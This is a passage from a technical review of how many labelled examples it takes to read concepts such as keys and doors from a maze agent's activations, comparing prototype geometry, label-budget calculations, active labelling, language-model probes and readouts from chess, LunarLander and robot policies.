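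Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026) found that that assumption failed in the networks they examined in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*. They derived a similar Gaussian formula for choosing among hundreds of categories at once, but it overestimated accuracy in every network. For the image network DINOv3, they had to enlarge all clouds by 32% to match the measured results. Extreme examples matter more when a picture could be mistaken for any of 999 wrong categories, which may be why Sorscher and colleagues' formula for pairs of categories fitted better.

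To find what caused the errors, Avidan and colleagues also rotated each cloud at random around its own centre. This preserves the cloud's size and the distances between centres but turns its spread away from the other concepts. DINOv3's accuracy rose from 85.5% to 100%, and every other network they list reached at least 99.9%, including some that started at little over 50%. The errors therefore came from the directions in which the clouds spread, not from their width or the distances between them.

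Those directions usually pointed to a few categories that were similar to the target concept or often appeared with it, such as snow leopards, jaguars and cheetahs for leopards. For a level door in the maze, these would presumably be green doors and key doors.

### Doors and keys in the maze

Clay and colleagues did not measure any of these quantities, and FCM is a different readout, but the two are related. Suppose we describe each picture by a list of 32,640 zeros and ones, one for each pair of neurons, that records whether the pair is active together. Dividing FCM's counts by the number of positive examples gives the average of those examples' lists, which is a prototype. FCM keeps only the ten largest entries and measures how well a new picture matches them.

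FCM has no second prototype to compare with. It uses a fixed threshold rather than the halfway point between two centres, so the formula does not give its error rate. More examples still make the prototype more accurate, but they cannot change how much new pictures of the concept vary.

FCM also reads at most 20 neurons when it keeps ten pairs. According to Sorscher and colleagues, using only M randomly chosen neurons divides a readout's signal-to-noise ratio by √(1 + D/M). In the first row of the example, using 20 random neurons would reduce accuracy with five labels from 95% to 88%. FCM should lose less accuracy because it selects neurons that are active in the examples.

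If the agent encodes level doors well, the theory predicts a curve like the first row, where most of the improvement comes from the first few labels. A badly encoded key could produce either of two curves. The clouds with and without a key might be wide along the line between them, as in the second row, where five labels already come close to the limit of 79%. Or the key might barely move the encoding. With a signal of 0.05, a dimension of 20 and 2% of the variance along the line, the limit is also 79%. But accuracy is only 59% with five labels and 71% with 50, so more labels would be worth collecting.

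FCM's poor results for keys with five examples fit either explanation. It is also possible that the agent encodes keys in a way that FCM fails to detect but prototypes could.

"No key" is also an odd concept for this theory, because it covers corridors, empty rooms and every kind of door. Its cloud is probably wider than the key's. If so, the size term predicts that a prototype readout with few labels will mistake many pictures without a key for pictures with one. The theory is not limited to object categories, and *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) applies it to rules that relate the parts of a visual puzzle. But a cloud made of many separate clumps is further from the smooth ellipsoid that the formula assumes.

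The agent's sparse code is another reason for caution. If only about eight neurons are active per picture, most neurons output almost nothing for most pictures and occasionally a large value, so their outputs are far from Gaussian. The sum of many such neurons would be closer to Gaussian, but a door's code may involve only a few.

Its dimension may also be fairly low. In Clay's earlier agent, three directions accounted for 47% of the variation, so D was at most about 14 across all pictures. ResNet50 had a dimension of about 35 within a typical category. In the first row of the example, reducing the dimension from 20 to 14 would lower accuracy by only about one percentage point with five labels, so the lower dimension alone would not explain a failure on keys.

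To check the predictions, a researcher would need a few hundred labelled pictures of each concept, preferably from many separate attempts at the tower, because consecutive pictures are nearly identical. Sorscher and colleagues used 500 per category. The researcher could calculate the centres, sizes, dimensions and overlaps for pictures with keys, pictures with level doors, and similar pictures with neither. The formula would then give a predicted accuracy with 1, 5 and 50 labels. Running prototypes and FCM on the same random sets of examples would show whether the formula holds for this agent and whether FCM fails on the same concepts.

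Five labelled pictures are too few to make these measurements. Their encodings can vary along at most four axes, so any cloud would appear to have four dimensions or fewer. Unlabelled pictures can stand in for "no key", but measuring the shape of the key cloud requires pictures of keys. The theory can therefore explain why five labels worked for one concept and failed for another, but someone who has only five labels cannot use it to predict whether they will be enough.

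## How many labelled examples does a reliable detector take?

For one concept, the level door, Clay and colleagues built FCM detectors from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 50 positive examples, with 100 random sets for each number. On the agent's encoding, detectors built from a single example were already significantly more accurate than guessing, and accuracy rose with more examples. On the autoencoder's encoding, accuracy improved only slightly and stayed far below the agent's. Even with 50 examples, FCM on the agent's encoding was less accurate than the classifier's own output layer, which was trained on millions of labels.

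The curve is plotted without stated values, so it doesn't establish how many examples a given accuracy takes. There is no such curve for keys, which FCM detected poorly from five examples. Under the geometric theory, 50 labelled examples might or might not improve the detection of keys.

### Better than chance is a low bar

With 500 test images, half of them containing the door, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. A detector that is right 55% of the time would therefore be significantly better than chance, even though it is wrong 45% of the time.

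The results also vary with the choice of examples. Clay and colleagues' curve shows the median and quartiles over the 100 sets, so a quarter of the detectors did worse than the bottom of each box. Someone who labels five pictures gets one of these detectors without knowing which. The comparison of six concepts instead gives 95% confidence intervals for the average over the sets. If accuracy had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across sets, the interval would extend only about 1.6 points either side of the average, but roughly one detector in three would be more than 8 points from it.

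Whether a detector is reliable also depends on the base rate, which is how often the concept appears in the pictures the detector is used on. Suppose a key detector has a recall of 80% and raises a false alarm in 20% of the pictures without a key. On a balanced test set, it is right 80% of the time. But if only 2% of the frames from the agent's camera show a key, then 20 out of 1,000 frames contain one. The detector correctly flags 16 of these but also flags 196 of the other 980, so only 16 of its 212 reports (7.5%) are correct.

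If p is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

The table shows the precision of a detector with a recall of 80%.

| False-alarm rate | Concept in 50% of frames | Concept in 10% | Concept in 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 31% | 7.5% |
| 5% | 94% | 64% | 25% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 62% |

If a key is present in 2% of frames, the detector's false-alarm rate must be below about 0.18% for nine out of ten of its reports to be correct. Accuracy is a poor measure because a detector that never reported a key would be right in 98% of frames.

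A detector with 7.5% precision can still be useful for collecting pictures of keys. A researcher would have to look through about 13 reported frames to find one, compared with 50 random frames. But a report from this detector would not be enough to claim that the agent had a key in view at a particular moment. That would require a higher evidence threshold, which would make the detector miss more keys.

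Clay and colleagues drew their 250 negative images for each concept from pictures of the other concepts. Their test therefore measures whether FCM confuses a level door with a green door or an orb. An agent's camera feed probably contains many more bare walls and corridors. FCM's false-alarm rate may be lower on those images, but the balanced test cannot confirm this.

Most of the benefit of combining several frames to reduce false alarms depends on the errors being independent, and they usually aren't. The agent moves only a little between frames, so whatever caused a false alarm in one frame is usually still in view in the next. If the errors were independent, requiring three reports in a row would lower the false-alarm rate from 20% to 0.8% and the recall from 80% to 51%. Precision at a base rate of 2% would then rise from 7.5% to 57%.

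### The cost of checking

Testing a detector can take more labels than building it. Suppose a researcher wants to show with 95% confidence that its accuracy is above 90%. If the true accuracy were exactly 90%, the chance of n correct answers in a row would be 0.9ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 29, so the researcher needs 29 labelled test examples if the detector makes no errors on them. If it makes one error, the researcher needs 46, and if it makes two, 61. With no errors, showing an accuracy above 95% takes 59 examples, and showing one above 99% takes 299.

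A detector that is right 95% of the time has only a 23% chance of passing the shortest of these tests, which requires getting 29 pictures right in a row. To have an 80% chance of showing that its accuracy is above 90%, it needs nearly 200 test labels, about 40 times the five that FCM used to build a detector.

For a rare concept, recall and false alarms need separate tests. Showing that recall is above 90% takes at least 29 pictures with a key. If keys appear in 2% of frames, a person would need to search about 1,450 random frames to find that many. Negatives are much easier to collect, but the limit on false alarms is stricter. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 1% takes 299 negatives without a false alarm, and showing that it is below the 0.18% from the example above takes about 1,650.

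A researcher who needs only precision can label a random sample of the frames in which the detector finds a key. This gives no estimate of recall, since any missed keys are in the other frames. Marking every concept of interest in each test frame also reduces the labelling work, because a picture of a green door can then serve as a negative for keys, orbs and level doors.

All these calculations assume the test pictures are independent. Suppose the correlation between a detector's errors in one frame and the next is 0.95, and it shrinks by the same factor with each further frame. A thousand consecutive frames would then be about as informative as 26 independent ones, fewer than the 29 required for the shortest test.

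### Choosing which frames to label

The same problem affects the labels used to build a detector. Clay and colleagues recommend that the examples for FCM be varied and representative of the concept. Ye, Milani and others measured how much the choice of examples matters in reinforcement learning, although they were training new agents rather than reading concepts from trained ones.

*LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) trains policies with a concept bottleneck. One part of the network, g, turns the picture into values for a list of named concepts, such as the position of a key. Another part, f, chooses the action from those values alone, so the policy is π(s) = f(g(s)), where s is the picture. A person can read the concepts from the bottleneck without a probe. But the designer has to choose the concepts in advance, and the labels shape what the agent learns, so this is a different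 task from looking for keys in an agent trained without those labels.

An earlier method for training such policies needed the correct concept values for every frame the agent met in training. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, that meant between 1 and 15 million labelled frames. Their own method, LICORICE, works with a fixed budget of labels, which it spends over several rounds:

1. Divide the budget equally among the rounds.
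2. Let the current policy act, and keep each frame with a small probability, usually 10%, until there are several times as many unlabelled candidates as labels to spend in this round.
3. Train five separate concept models on all the labels collected so far.
4. Label a batch of the candidates on which the five models disagree most. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the round's labels run out.
5. Continue training the policy's concept part, g, on all the labels. Then freeze it and train the action part, f, by reinforcement learning.
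6. Start the next round with the improved policy.

For a concept with separate categories, disagreement is the share of models whose prediction differs from the most common one. If three models predict that the key is in column 3, one predicts column 2 and one predicts column 5, the disagreement is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. For a continuous quantity such as speed, disagreement is the variance of the five predictions.

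DoorKey is the closest of their tests to the Obstacle Tower. The agent sees a small grid from above and has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The budget was 300 labels in two rounds. Each round had 150 labels and 1,500 candidates, which took about 15,000 steps of play to collect. One label here covers the values of all the concepts in one frame. DoorKey has 12 concepts, including the positions of the agent, key and door, whether the door is open, and which neighbouring cells the agent can enter, so the 300 labels contain 3,600 separate judgements.

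| Environment | Labelled frames | Concepts per frame | Share of best reward | Concept error | Frames labelled by the earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole (balance a pole) | 500 | 4 | 100% | 0.02 (mean squared error) | 4 million |
| DoorKey | 300 | 12 | 99% | 5% | 4 million |
| DynamicObstacles (avoid moving balls) | 300 | 11 | 99% | 0% | 1 million |
| Boxing (Atari game) | 3,000 | 8 | 100% | 5% | 15 million |
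| Pong (Atari game) | 5,000 | 7 | 100% | 24% | 10 million |

The two Atari games needed more labels partly because their concepts have many more possible values. No concept in DoorKey has more than six, while each coordinate in Boxing has 160 or 210 and one concept in Pong has 704. A yes-or-no question such as "is a key visible?" has only two, so it is closer to the DoorKey concepts.

Ye and colleagues found these budgets by adding labels until the agent reached 99% of the best reward and, for Pong, until the concept error also fell below 25%. A budget large enough for good play may be too small for accurate concepts. With 1,000 labels, the Pong agent earned 99% of the best reward, although 65% of its concept values were wrong. In DoorKey, reward and concept accuracy improved together. With 100, 200 and 300 labels, the agent earned 77%, 93% and 99% of the best reward, and its concept error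 was 26%, 9% and 5%.

### How much the choice of frames matters

For comparison, Ye and colleagues also used all their DoorKey labels on the first frames the agent encountered. The concept error was 51% with 100 of these consecutive frames and 45% with 300. With frames taken at random intervals, it was 30% with 100 labels and 27% with 300, so 100 spaced-out labels gave a lower error than 300 consecutive ones.

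They then removed parts of LICORICE one at a time, keeping the budget at 300 labels. Without the random spacing, the DoorKey error rose from 5% to 20% and the reward fell from 99% to 78%. The labelled frames were also much more alike; the average distance between a frame's concept values and those of its ten nearest neighbours fell from 1.12 to 0.25. Without the selection by disagreement, the error was 16% and the reward 82%. Using all the labels in a single round raised the error only to 9% and left the reward unchanged.

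The most useful part differed between environments. In PixelCartPole, using a single round cut the reward to 53%. An untrained agent drops the pole almost immediately, so its frames show little of the situations a skilled agent will face. Spacing made hardly any difference in DynamicObstacles, where the moving balls already make successive frames different. Each result is an average over only five training runs, and some varied widely between runs. In DynamicObstacles, the average reward without selection by disagreement was 58%, with a standard deviation of 53 percentage points.

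These results also relied on more labels than the budgets suggest. Ye and colleagues chose the number of rounds for each environment and budget by comparing the final rewards and concept errors, which they measured over 100 episodes with the correct concept values for every frame. Tuning FCM's threshold on extra images has the same problem. The simulators supplied the correct values automatically, but a person labelling a camera feed would need another way to choose the number of rounds.

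A finished agent doesn't change, so its frames don't drift between rounds and a researcher can collect all the candidates at once. Spacing and disagreement are still useful. With FCM, one could build five patterns from the five examples, leaving out a different one each time, and then label the frames on which the five detectors disagree. These frames should not also be used as the test set, because they would be harder than average and accuracy on them would not reflect the detector's performance on ordinary frames.

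No method of choosing frames from an agent's run can provide examples from places the agent never reaches. Clay and colleagues' classifier also learned to recognise the pieces of the tower's box-pushing puzzles, but the researchers left this concept out of the comparison because the curious agent didn't get far enough to encounter any. A researcher could take images of these pieces from another agent's run and pass them through the curious agent's network. A detector trained on the resulting activations would show how the network responds to an object it had no opportunity to learn about.

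Ye and colleagues also replaced the annotator with GPT-4o, a 2024 model that can interpret pictures. It got 30% of the concept values in DoorKey wrong, including 38% of its answers about whether the door was open. The agent trained on these labels had a concept error of 31% and reached 83% of the best reward. In Boxing, GPT-4o placed the players within five pixels of their true coordinates less than a quarter of the time, and the agent reached only 22% of the best reward. Newer models would probably label these pictures much better, but as the DoorKey result shows, a detector trained on consistently wrong labels learns the same mistakes, and adding more of those labels doesn't correct them.

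### Extra negatives

More recent measurements of how many labels a probe needs come mostly from language models. A language model's layer usually has thousands of activations per word or word fragment, so the label counts may not transfer to an agent with 256, though the patterns are more likely to.

A detector for keys has few positive examples to train on and almost unlimited negatives. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) studied this imbalance in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers. In one condition, they used equal numbers of positives and negatives. In the other, they always used 1,750 negatives for spam and 340 for dishonesty, however many positives there were. For most probes, they gave each positive example more weight to keep the negatives from dominating.

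The measure of performance was AUC, the probability that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised the average AUC of the five best kinds of probe by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. Recall at a false-alarm rate of 1% rose by about nine percentage points for spam and three for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUC was zero for spam and 0.007 for dishonesty.

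This fits the earlier comparison with support vector machines, where the detector wrongly relied on a background neuron when none of the few negative examples happened to activate it. With hundreds of negative examples, this rarely happens. FCM can't use negative examples, so adding more doesn't help it.

If keys are visible in 2% of frames, about 20 of 1,000 random frames labelled negative without checking would show a key. That is a small share of the negatives but more than the labelled positives when there are only five or ten, so it is worth quickly checking the highest-scoring negatives.

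The advantage was less clear when the probes were tested on text messages instead of emails. Those trained with 1 to 10 positives and many negatives had a slightly higher AUC than the balanced ones, but their recall was about three points lower. In the maze, negatives from brightly lit floors might similarly fail to improve a detector used on dark ones.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write additional spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real emails. Increasing the positives tenfold or more made the results worse on average, apparently because the probes began to learn the style of the artificial emails. A researcher working with a maze agent could produce extra positives by changing the simulator's lighting or moving the camera slightly, but a probe trained on many variants of one key may overfit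 in the same way.

### Covering the different kinds of case

The number of labels needed also depends on how many different situations a concept covers. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on conversations to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow the user's instruction. Each concept came in four to six kinds. High-stakes situations, for example, included medical notes, doctor-patient conversations and records of a model using software tools.

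Checkervarty compared the concepts by their half-gain size, the number of training samples that gives half of a probe's eventual improvement. The samples contained equal numbers of positives and negatives. The median was 22 samples each for high-stakes situations and harmful replies, but 164 for following instructions. When the training samples were all of the same kind as the test conversations, every concept needed only 7 to 17.

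The concepts differed in how well a probe trained on one kind of example worked on other kinds. When a probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation was tested on the others, its AUC was 0.98 on artificial conversations and 0.87 on real ones. For following instructions, the AUCs were 0.80 and 0.59. Training a probe to detect unjustified refusals, for example, does little to help it detect replies that contradict a document.

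Checkervarty turns this into a rule for planning. If a concept has K kinds, and T is the average AUC when a probe trained on one kind is tested on the others, the half-gain size for a single kind should be multiplied by about

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

T and R are both 1 when the kinds transfer perfectly. When they don't transfer at all, T is 0.5 and R is K, so each kind needs its own labels. The formula's estimate was within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of 14 kinds with real conversations and 8 of 13 with artificial ones.

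The tower's five visual themes could be treated as five kinds of door. Suppose ten labels are enough for half the improvement within one theme. If a detector built on that theme has an AUC of 0.95 on the others, R is 1.4 and the estimate is 14 labels. An AUC of only 0.6 would raise R to 4.2 and the estimate to 42. Pleines and colleagues' agent climbed far fewer floors in unfamiliar themes, so the detector may not transfer well either. If FCM's five labels are spread evenly across the themes, they include at most one door from each.

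A probe needs considerably more labelled examples than the half-gain size to get close to its best performance. On the largest model Checkervarty tested, the probes for high-stakes situations and harmful replies came within a few hundredths of their 590-sample AUC with only 80 samples. The probes for following instructions were still 0.08 to 0.21 short.

### From 100 labels to 1,000

With a hundred labels or more, each further improvement takes many more labels. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, trained linear probes to recognise whether sentences from company reports and news articles dealt with environmental, social or governance topics. They used four language models, giving 12 combinations of model and topic, and tested every probe on the same 500 sentences.

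On average across the 12 combinations, the probes were right 86% of the time with 100 labels, 88% with 250, 89% with 500 and 90% with 1,000. Ten times as many labels therefore raised accuracy by about four percentage points.

With 100 labels, the probes were at least as accurate as the language model's own yes-or-no answer in 8 of the 12 combinations. In 7 of the 12, they also matched a more elaborate method that used 1,000 labels to extract concept vectors from the activations. With 250 labels, the numbers rose to 11 and 9. Both comparisons are useful, but matching either method does not guarantee a reliable detector. With 100 labels, the governance probes averaged 81% accuracy, but always answering "no" would have been right about 75% of the time because only about a quarter of the governance test sentences were positive.

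Hazenoot and colleagues also used more labels than their smallest training sets contained. They chose the wording around each sentence partly by testing candidates on all 2,000 labelled sentences, and used 500 of them to decide how to combine the activations from different words. Someone with only 100 labels would have much less information for making these choices. Neither choice arises for the maze agent, because it receives a picture without text and produces a single encoding of it.

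### Label ranges by purpose

The ranges below are for one visible object, except in the last row. They assume the labelled frames come from many different moments in the agent's experience. The ranges based on language models are starting points for an experiment, because nobody has measured them on the maze agent.

| Purpose | Labels | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether five labels or fewer can pick up the concept at all | 1–5 positives to build, about 20 balanced labels to test | FCM's curve for the level door. A detector with 80% accuracy has an 80% chance of getting at least 15 of 20 right, which guessing does only 2% of the time |
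| Collect candidate pictures for a person to check | 5–10 positives and several hundred negatives, unchecked if the object is rare | Tyagi and Heimersheim, on language models |
| Cover several visual themes | About 10 per theme for half the improvement if the themes transfer poorly, and possibly several hundred in total to approach the best result | Checkervarty, on language models |
| Bring a linear probe within a few points of its accuracy with 1,000 labels | 100–250 | Hazenoot and colleagues, on language models |
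| Show that accuracy is above 90% | 29 test labels without an error, or nearly 200 for a detector that is right 95% of the time | Binomial calculation |
| Trust individual reports of an object that appears in 2% of frames | At least 29 positives and 300 negatives for testing, and about 1,650 negatives if nine in ten reports must be right | Base-rate calculation |
| Train a new agent whose actions depend on named concepts | 300–500 frames in simple environments and 3,000–5,000 in Atari games, each labelled with all the concepts | Ye and colleagues |

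## What has been read out of other agents, and with how many labels?

Researchers have read concepts from agents that play chess, land a simulated spacecraft and control real robot arms. They usually had thousands of labels, nearly all assigned by software, so we can learn little from their results about learning from five examples. But the results show what kinds of concept a readout can find, and the robot experiments also test whether concepts can be read well from single neurons.

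### Chess positions that a program can label

DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched its network for concepts that human players use. They defined a concept as a function that takes a position and returns a number, such as 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Many of their functions came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that scores features such as king safety and threats. They wrote another 116 themselves, for features such as forks and pins.

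Such a function computes a label in a moment. McGrath and colleagues trained a linear probe for each concept on 50,363 to 100,000 positions from a set of 100,000 recorded human games. On positions not used for training, the probe on the tenth of AlphaZero's 20 main layers explained over 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Many concepts were easier to read from the hidden layers than from the input.

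Threats were easiest to read in an early layer, and accuracy fell sharply in later ones. Clay and colleagues applied FCM only to the last hidden layer, so an earlier layer of the maze agent might have given better results for keys.

Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, trained agents on boards of 4 × 5 and 6 × 6 squares because few research groups have the resources to train a copy of AlphaZero. Training took 25,000 games on the smaller board and 200,000 on the larger, compared with an estimate they cite of 44 million for AlphaZero. They probed for four concepts: an available checkmate, being in check, having more material, and a threat to the opponent's queen. For each probe, a program labelled 250,000 positive and 250,000 negative positions, a fifth of which were held back for testing.

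The accuracies appear only in plots, but two of the results are relevant to the maze. In the 6 × 6 agent, probes could detect a material advantage and an available checkmate before training began, so a readout can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. In the 4 × 5 agent, a shortage of labels cannot explain why being in check remained hard to read throughout training, even though the agent learned to draw almost every game, which is the correct result with best play.

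### Naming single neurons with logical formulas

In *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025) started from a neuron and searched for a concept that describes when it is active, the reverse of probing, which goes from a concept to matching activations. One agent played blackjack, and the other played LunarLander, in which a small craft has to land on a pad. Both had three layers of 64 neurons and learned to estimate the future reward of each action.

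The method works as follows:

1. Divide each continuous quantity in the game, such as height or sideways speed, into four intervals. The boundaries go where the agent's estimate of future reward changes most. Each interval is a basic concept.
2. Record the states in which the neuron's output is above zero.
3. Score each concept by how well it overlaps with those states.
4. Combine concepts with "and", "or" and "not", keep the ten best formulas and extend them again, up to a length of five.

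The score is the Jaccard similarity. If A is the set of states in which the neuron is active and C is the set in which the concept is true, then

J = |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|

Suppose a neuron is active in states 1 to 4. The craft's left leg touches the ground in states 1 to 6, and its right leg in states 1 to 4, 7 and 8. Either leg alone scores 4/6, or 0.67, and "left or right" scores 4/8, or 0.5. "Left and right" scores 1 because it is true in exactly the states where the neuron is active. This formula scored 0.984 for a real neuron in the LunarLander agent. In the blackjack agent, "the player's total is between 17 and 21" scored 0.92 for one neuron.

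Jiang and colleagues used 100,000 steps of play to set the intervals and another 10,000 states to match neurons with formulas. Nobody had to label them, because the game supplies heights, speeds and card totals as numbers. Both agents also receive these numbers as input, whereas the maze agent works from pixels.

A high score can be misleading if the neuron is active most of the time, because a formula that is always true scores 0.95 for a neuron active in 95% of states. Jiang and colleagues left out neurons active in fewer than 5% of states but set no upper limit. Their highest score, 0.999, was for a formula that is true at great height, at high sideways speed, or in several kinds of flight with the right leg off the ground. These conditions could cover much of a typical descent. They also report no scores for states not used in the search.

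To check the neurons' names, they changed the state and watched the agent. When they moved the craft from the right of the pad to the left, a neuron named for the right-hand side switched off and the agent fired a different engine. But moving the craft affects every neuron that responds to position, so this does not show that the named neuron caused the agent to switch engines.

The average score fell steadily as Jiang and colleagues made the layers wider. They attribute this to larger networks spreading what they have learned over more neurons. If so, naming single neurons should be harder in robot policies, whose layers have thousands of activations.

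### How far along is the robot?

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually start with a network trained on images and text, called the backbone, and train it further on recorded robot demonstrations. These policies have therefore been trained on words such as "bowl", and they learn largely by imitation instead of trial and error. This makes a bowl concept in one of them less surprising than a door concept in the maze agent.

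Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, looked for a quantity that the instruction does not mention, namely how much of the task remains. They studied π0.5, an openly available policy. For step t of a successful recording that lasts T steps, the label is

ζ = 1 − t/T

so it falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. A clock is enough to compute it. The probe is linear, with about 2,000 weights, and they trained it on 300 simulated recordings or 360 from a real arm, setting aside a fifth of each for validation. Every frame has a label, though neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

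On new successful runs in simulation, the probe explained 83% of the variation in remaining time. A monitor can also detect failures by comparing the probe's estimate with the usual pace. If successful runs take 200 steps on average, a quarter of the task should remain at step 150. If the robot has dropped the object and the probe still estimates that 70% remains, the run is 45 percentage points behind. The monitor raises an alarm when this gap exceeds its threshold.

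In simulation, this monitor separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUC of 0.91. The best competing method reached 0.93 but also needed 300 recordings of failures. On the real arm, the monitor had to separate moments after a failure from all others, and its overall AUC was 0.78. The AUC ranged from 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy to 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, which is far worse than guessing. When Bhardwaj and colleagues left the coffee-bean task out of the probe's training, the AUC for that task was 0.84. Each task had only 20 test runs, so the results for single tasks are probably unreliable.

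The same kind of probe explained only 69% of the variation when applied to the backbone before any robot training. Training on actions therefore seems to have made progress easier to read. Clay and colleagues similarly found that learning to act gave a more readable encoding than learning to reconstruct images.

An accurate readout of progress may still depend on a spurious correlation. In an earlier study, *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a probe trained on 400 recordings explained 95% of the variation in progress. The researchers then changed the instruction but kept the same images, for example replacing "put the pear onto the plate" with "put the apple onto the plate". The robot was now making no progress on the stated task, but the probe's output hardly changed. The probe had apparently learned what the scene looks like at each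 stage, regardless of the instruction.

The policy had a similar weakness. It reached for the original fruit in all ten runs with a changed instruction. The probe was then retrained with such mismatched instructions, labelled as no progress. This made it respond to the wording, but the share of variation it explained fell to 33%.

### Learned features against raw neurons

The most direct test of whether single neurons are good units for reading concepts comes from Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If h is the list of activations, the reconstruction is

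ĥ = b + Σ αᵢuᵢ

where uᵢ is the direction of feature i, αᵢ is how strongly that feature is on (zero or more), and b is a constant. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ αᵢ. The second term makes it costly to turn features on, so most of them stay at zero. For OpenVLA, one of their three policies, the dictionary had 16,384 features for 4,096 activations, and about 50 were on at a time.

Fong and Vedaldi found that concepts in image classifiers share neurons. A dictionary can undo this by giving each concept its own feature.

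Fitting the dictionary takes no labels, but naming its features does. Ahmed and colleagues accepted a name only if the feature was on at least 50 times, the concept was true at least 90% of the time when the feature was on, and the feature was on for at least 5% of the concept's occurrences. The name then had to pass the same test on new runs. Concepts included "the pot is grasped" and "the hand will close next".

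In simulation, the simulator labelled every frame. On the real robot, software computed the labels from the arm's position, sensors in its hand, and the outlines of objects in the camera images. A person checked these labels on 30 demonstrations and found no errors. The robot made only 19 attempts at putting a pot and its lid on a stove and 22 at stacking cups, and five attempts at each task were held out.

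Ahmed and colleagues then applied the same naming rule to raw coordinates (the individual numbers in the list of activations) and to random directions. The table shows how many concepts had names that held on new runs. The action expert is a separate part of the network that turns random noise into a movement over several steps.

| Policy | Task | Learned features | Raw coordinates | Random directions |
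|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA, simulated | Lift a pot | 37–39 | 22–29 | 14 |
| LingBot-VLA, simulated | Press a bell | 16–23 | 12–14 | 12 |
| π0.5, simulated | Four tasks, range per task | 42–53 | 13–16 | 8–11 |
| π0.5, real robot, backbone | Stove | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5, real robot, backbone | Cups | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5, real robot, action expert, last step | Stove / cups | 5 / 8 | 1 / 2 | 0 / 0 |
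| π0.5, real robot, action expert, first step | Stove / cups | 0 / 0 | 4 / 4 | 0 / 0 |

On OpenVLA, only the dictionary fitted to the trained policy produced names that held up. Raw coordinates, random directions and a dictionary fitted to an untrained copy produced none, and neither did the neurons inside the network's layers, which are more like the maze agent's neurons than raw coordinates are. When Ahmed and colleagues shuffled the labels, the naming rule produced no names, so the dictionary's advantage is not a chance result of having more candidates than there are coordinates.

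The dictionary's advantage over neurons was smaller in π0.5's action expert, the part that produces the robot's movements. There, neurons covered 6 to 8 concepts per simulated task and the dictionary 7 to 10, though nearly all the neurons' concepts applied to the whole planned movement rather than to a particular step. On the real robot, raw coordinates did better than the dictionary at the action expert's first step.

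When Ahmed and colleagues held a feature at a high value in OpenVLA, the arm also tended to move in the direction the feature was named for. For 12 of 14 movements, it did so in at least 92% of steps, compared with at most 25% before. In π0.5, the same manipulation moved the arm in the opposite direction, even though the features had passed the naming test.

### What this implies for fast concept mapping

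The raw activations contained the concepts, even though the table shows zeros. Linear probes that Ahmed and colleagues trained on the real robot's activations had a median AUC above 0.99 for both tasks. But the information was spread over many coordinates, so no single coordinate was precise enough to be given a name.

FCM falls between these two readouts. It combines up to 20 neurons, so none of them has to be precise, but each has to respond clearly enough to stand out in five examples. Suppose 100 neurons each output 5 on average without a key in view and 5.3 with one, and each fluctuates independently with a standard deviation of 1. If half the pictures show a key, the best cutoff on a single neuron is right 56% of the time, while the best cutoff on the sum of all 100 outputs is right 93% of the time. Both neurons in a pair are above their averages in 31% of pictures with a key, compared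 with 25% of all pictures for an unrelated pair. Five examples are too few to detect so small a difference among 32,640 pairs, so FCM would miss a key that a linear probe with plenty of labels could find.

The maze agent's code is probably easier for FCM, because it is already sparse without a dictionary. But the comparison is a good reason not to expect FCM to work on the raw neurons of a large robot policy. It also makes it plausible that the maze agent's poor results on keys are due to a spread-out code.

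One could fit a dictionary first and then run FCM on its features. None of these studies tried this, and the evidence on whether it would work is mixed. In one layer of π0.5's backbone, 66 of 8,192 features are on at a time. If unrelated features turned on independently and equally often, the expected number on in three or more of five examples would be only about 0.04, so coincidences would hardly matter. But the naming rule accepts features that are on for as little as 5% of a concept's occurrences, and a feature at that minimum would be off in all five examples 77% of the time.

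The dictionary also requires recordings instead of labels. Ahmed and colleagues used 1.73 million lists of activations from the backbone for the stove task alone. The maze simulator could produce that many pictures in about seven hours, but a real robot is much slower. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) describes a smaller dictionary, with 2,048 features, fitted to 500 robot runs.

There is less evidence for small agents. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) fitted a dictionary to an agent whose encodings, like the maze agent's, have 256 numbers. The agent first trained on scripted games, then learned by trial and error to sort shapes into four buckets according to a hidden rule. The concepts were the agent's choices of shape and bucket, so its moves supplied the labels.

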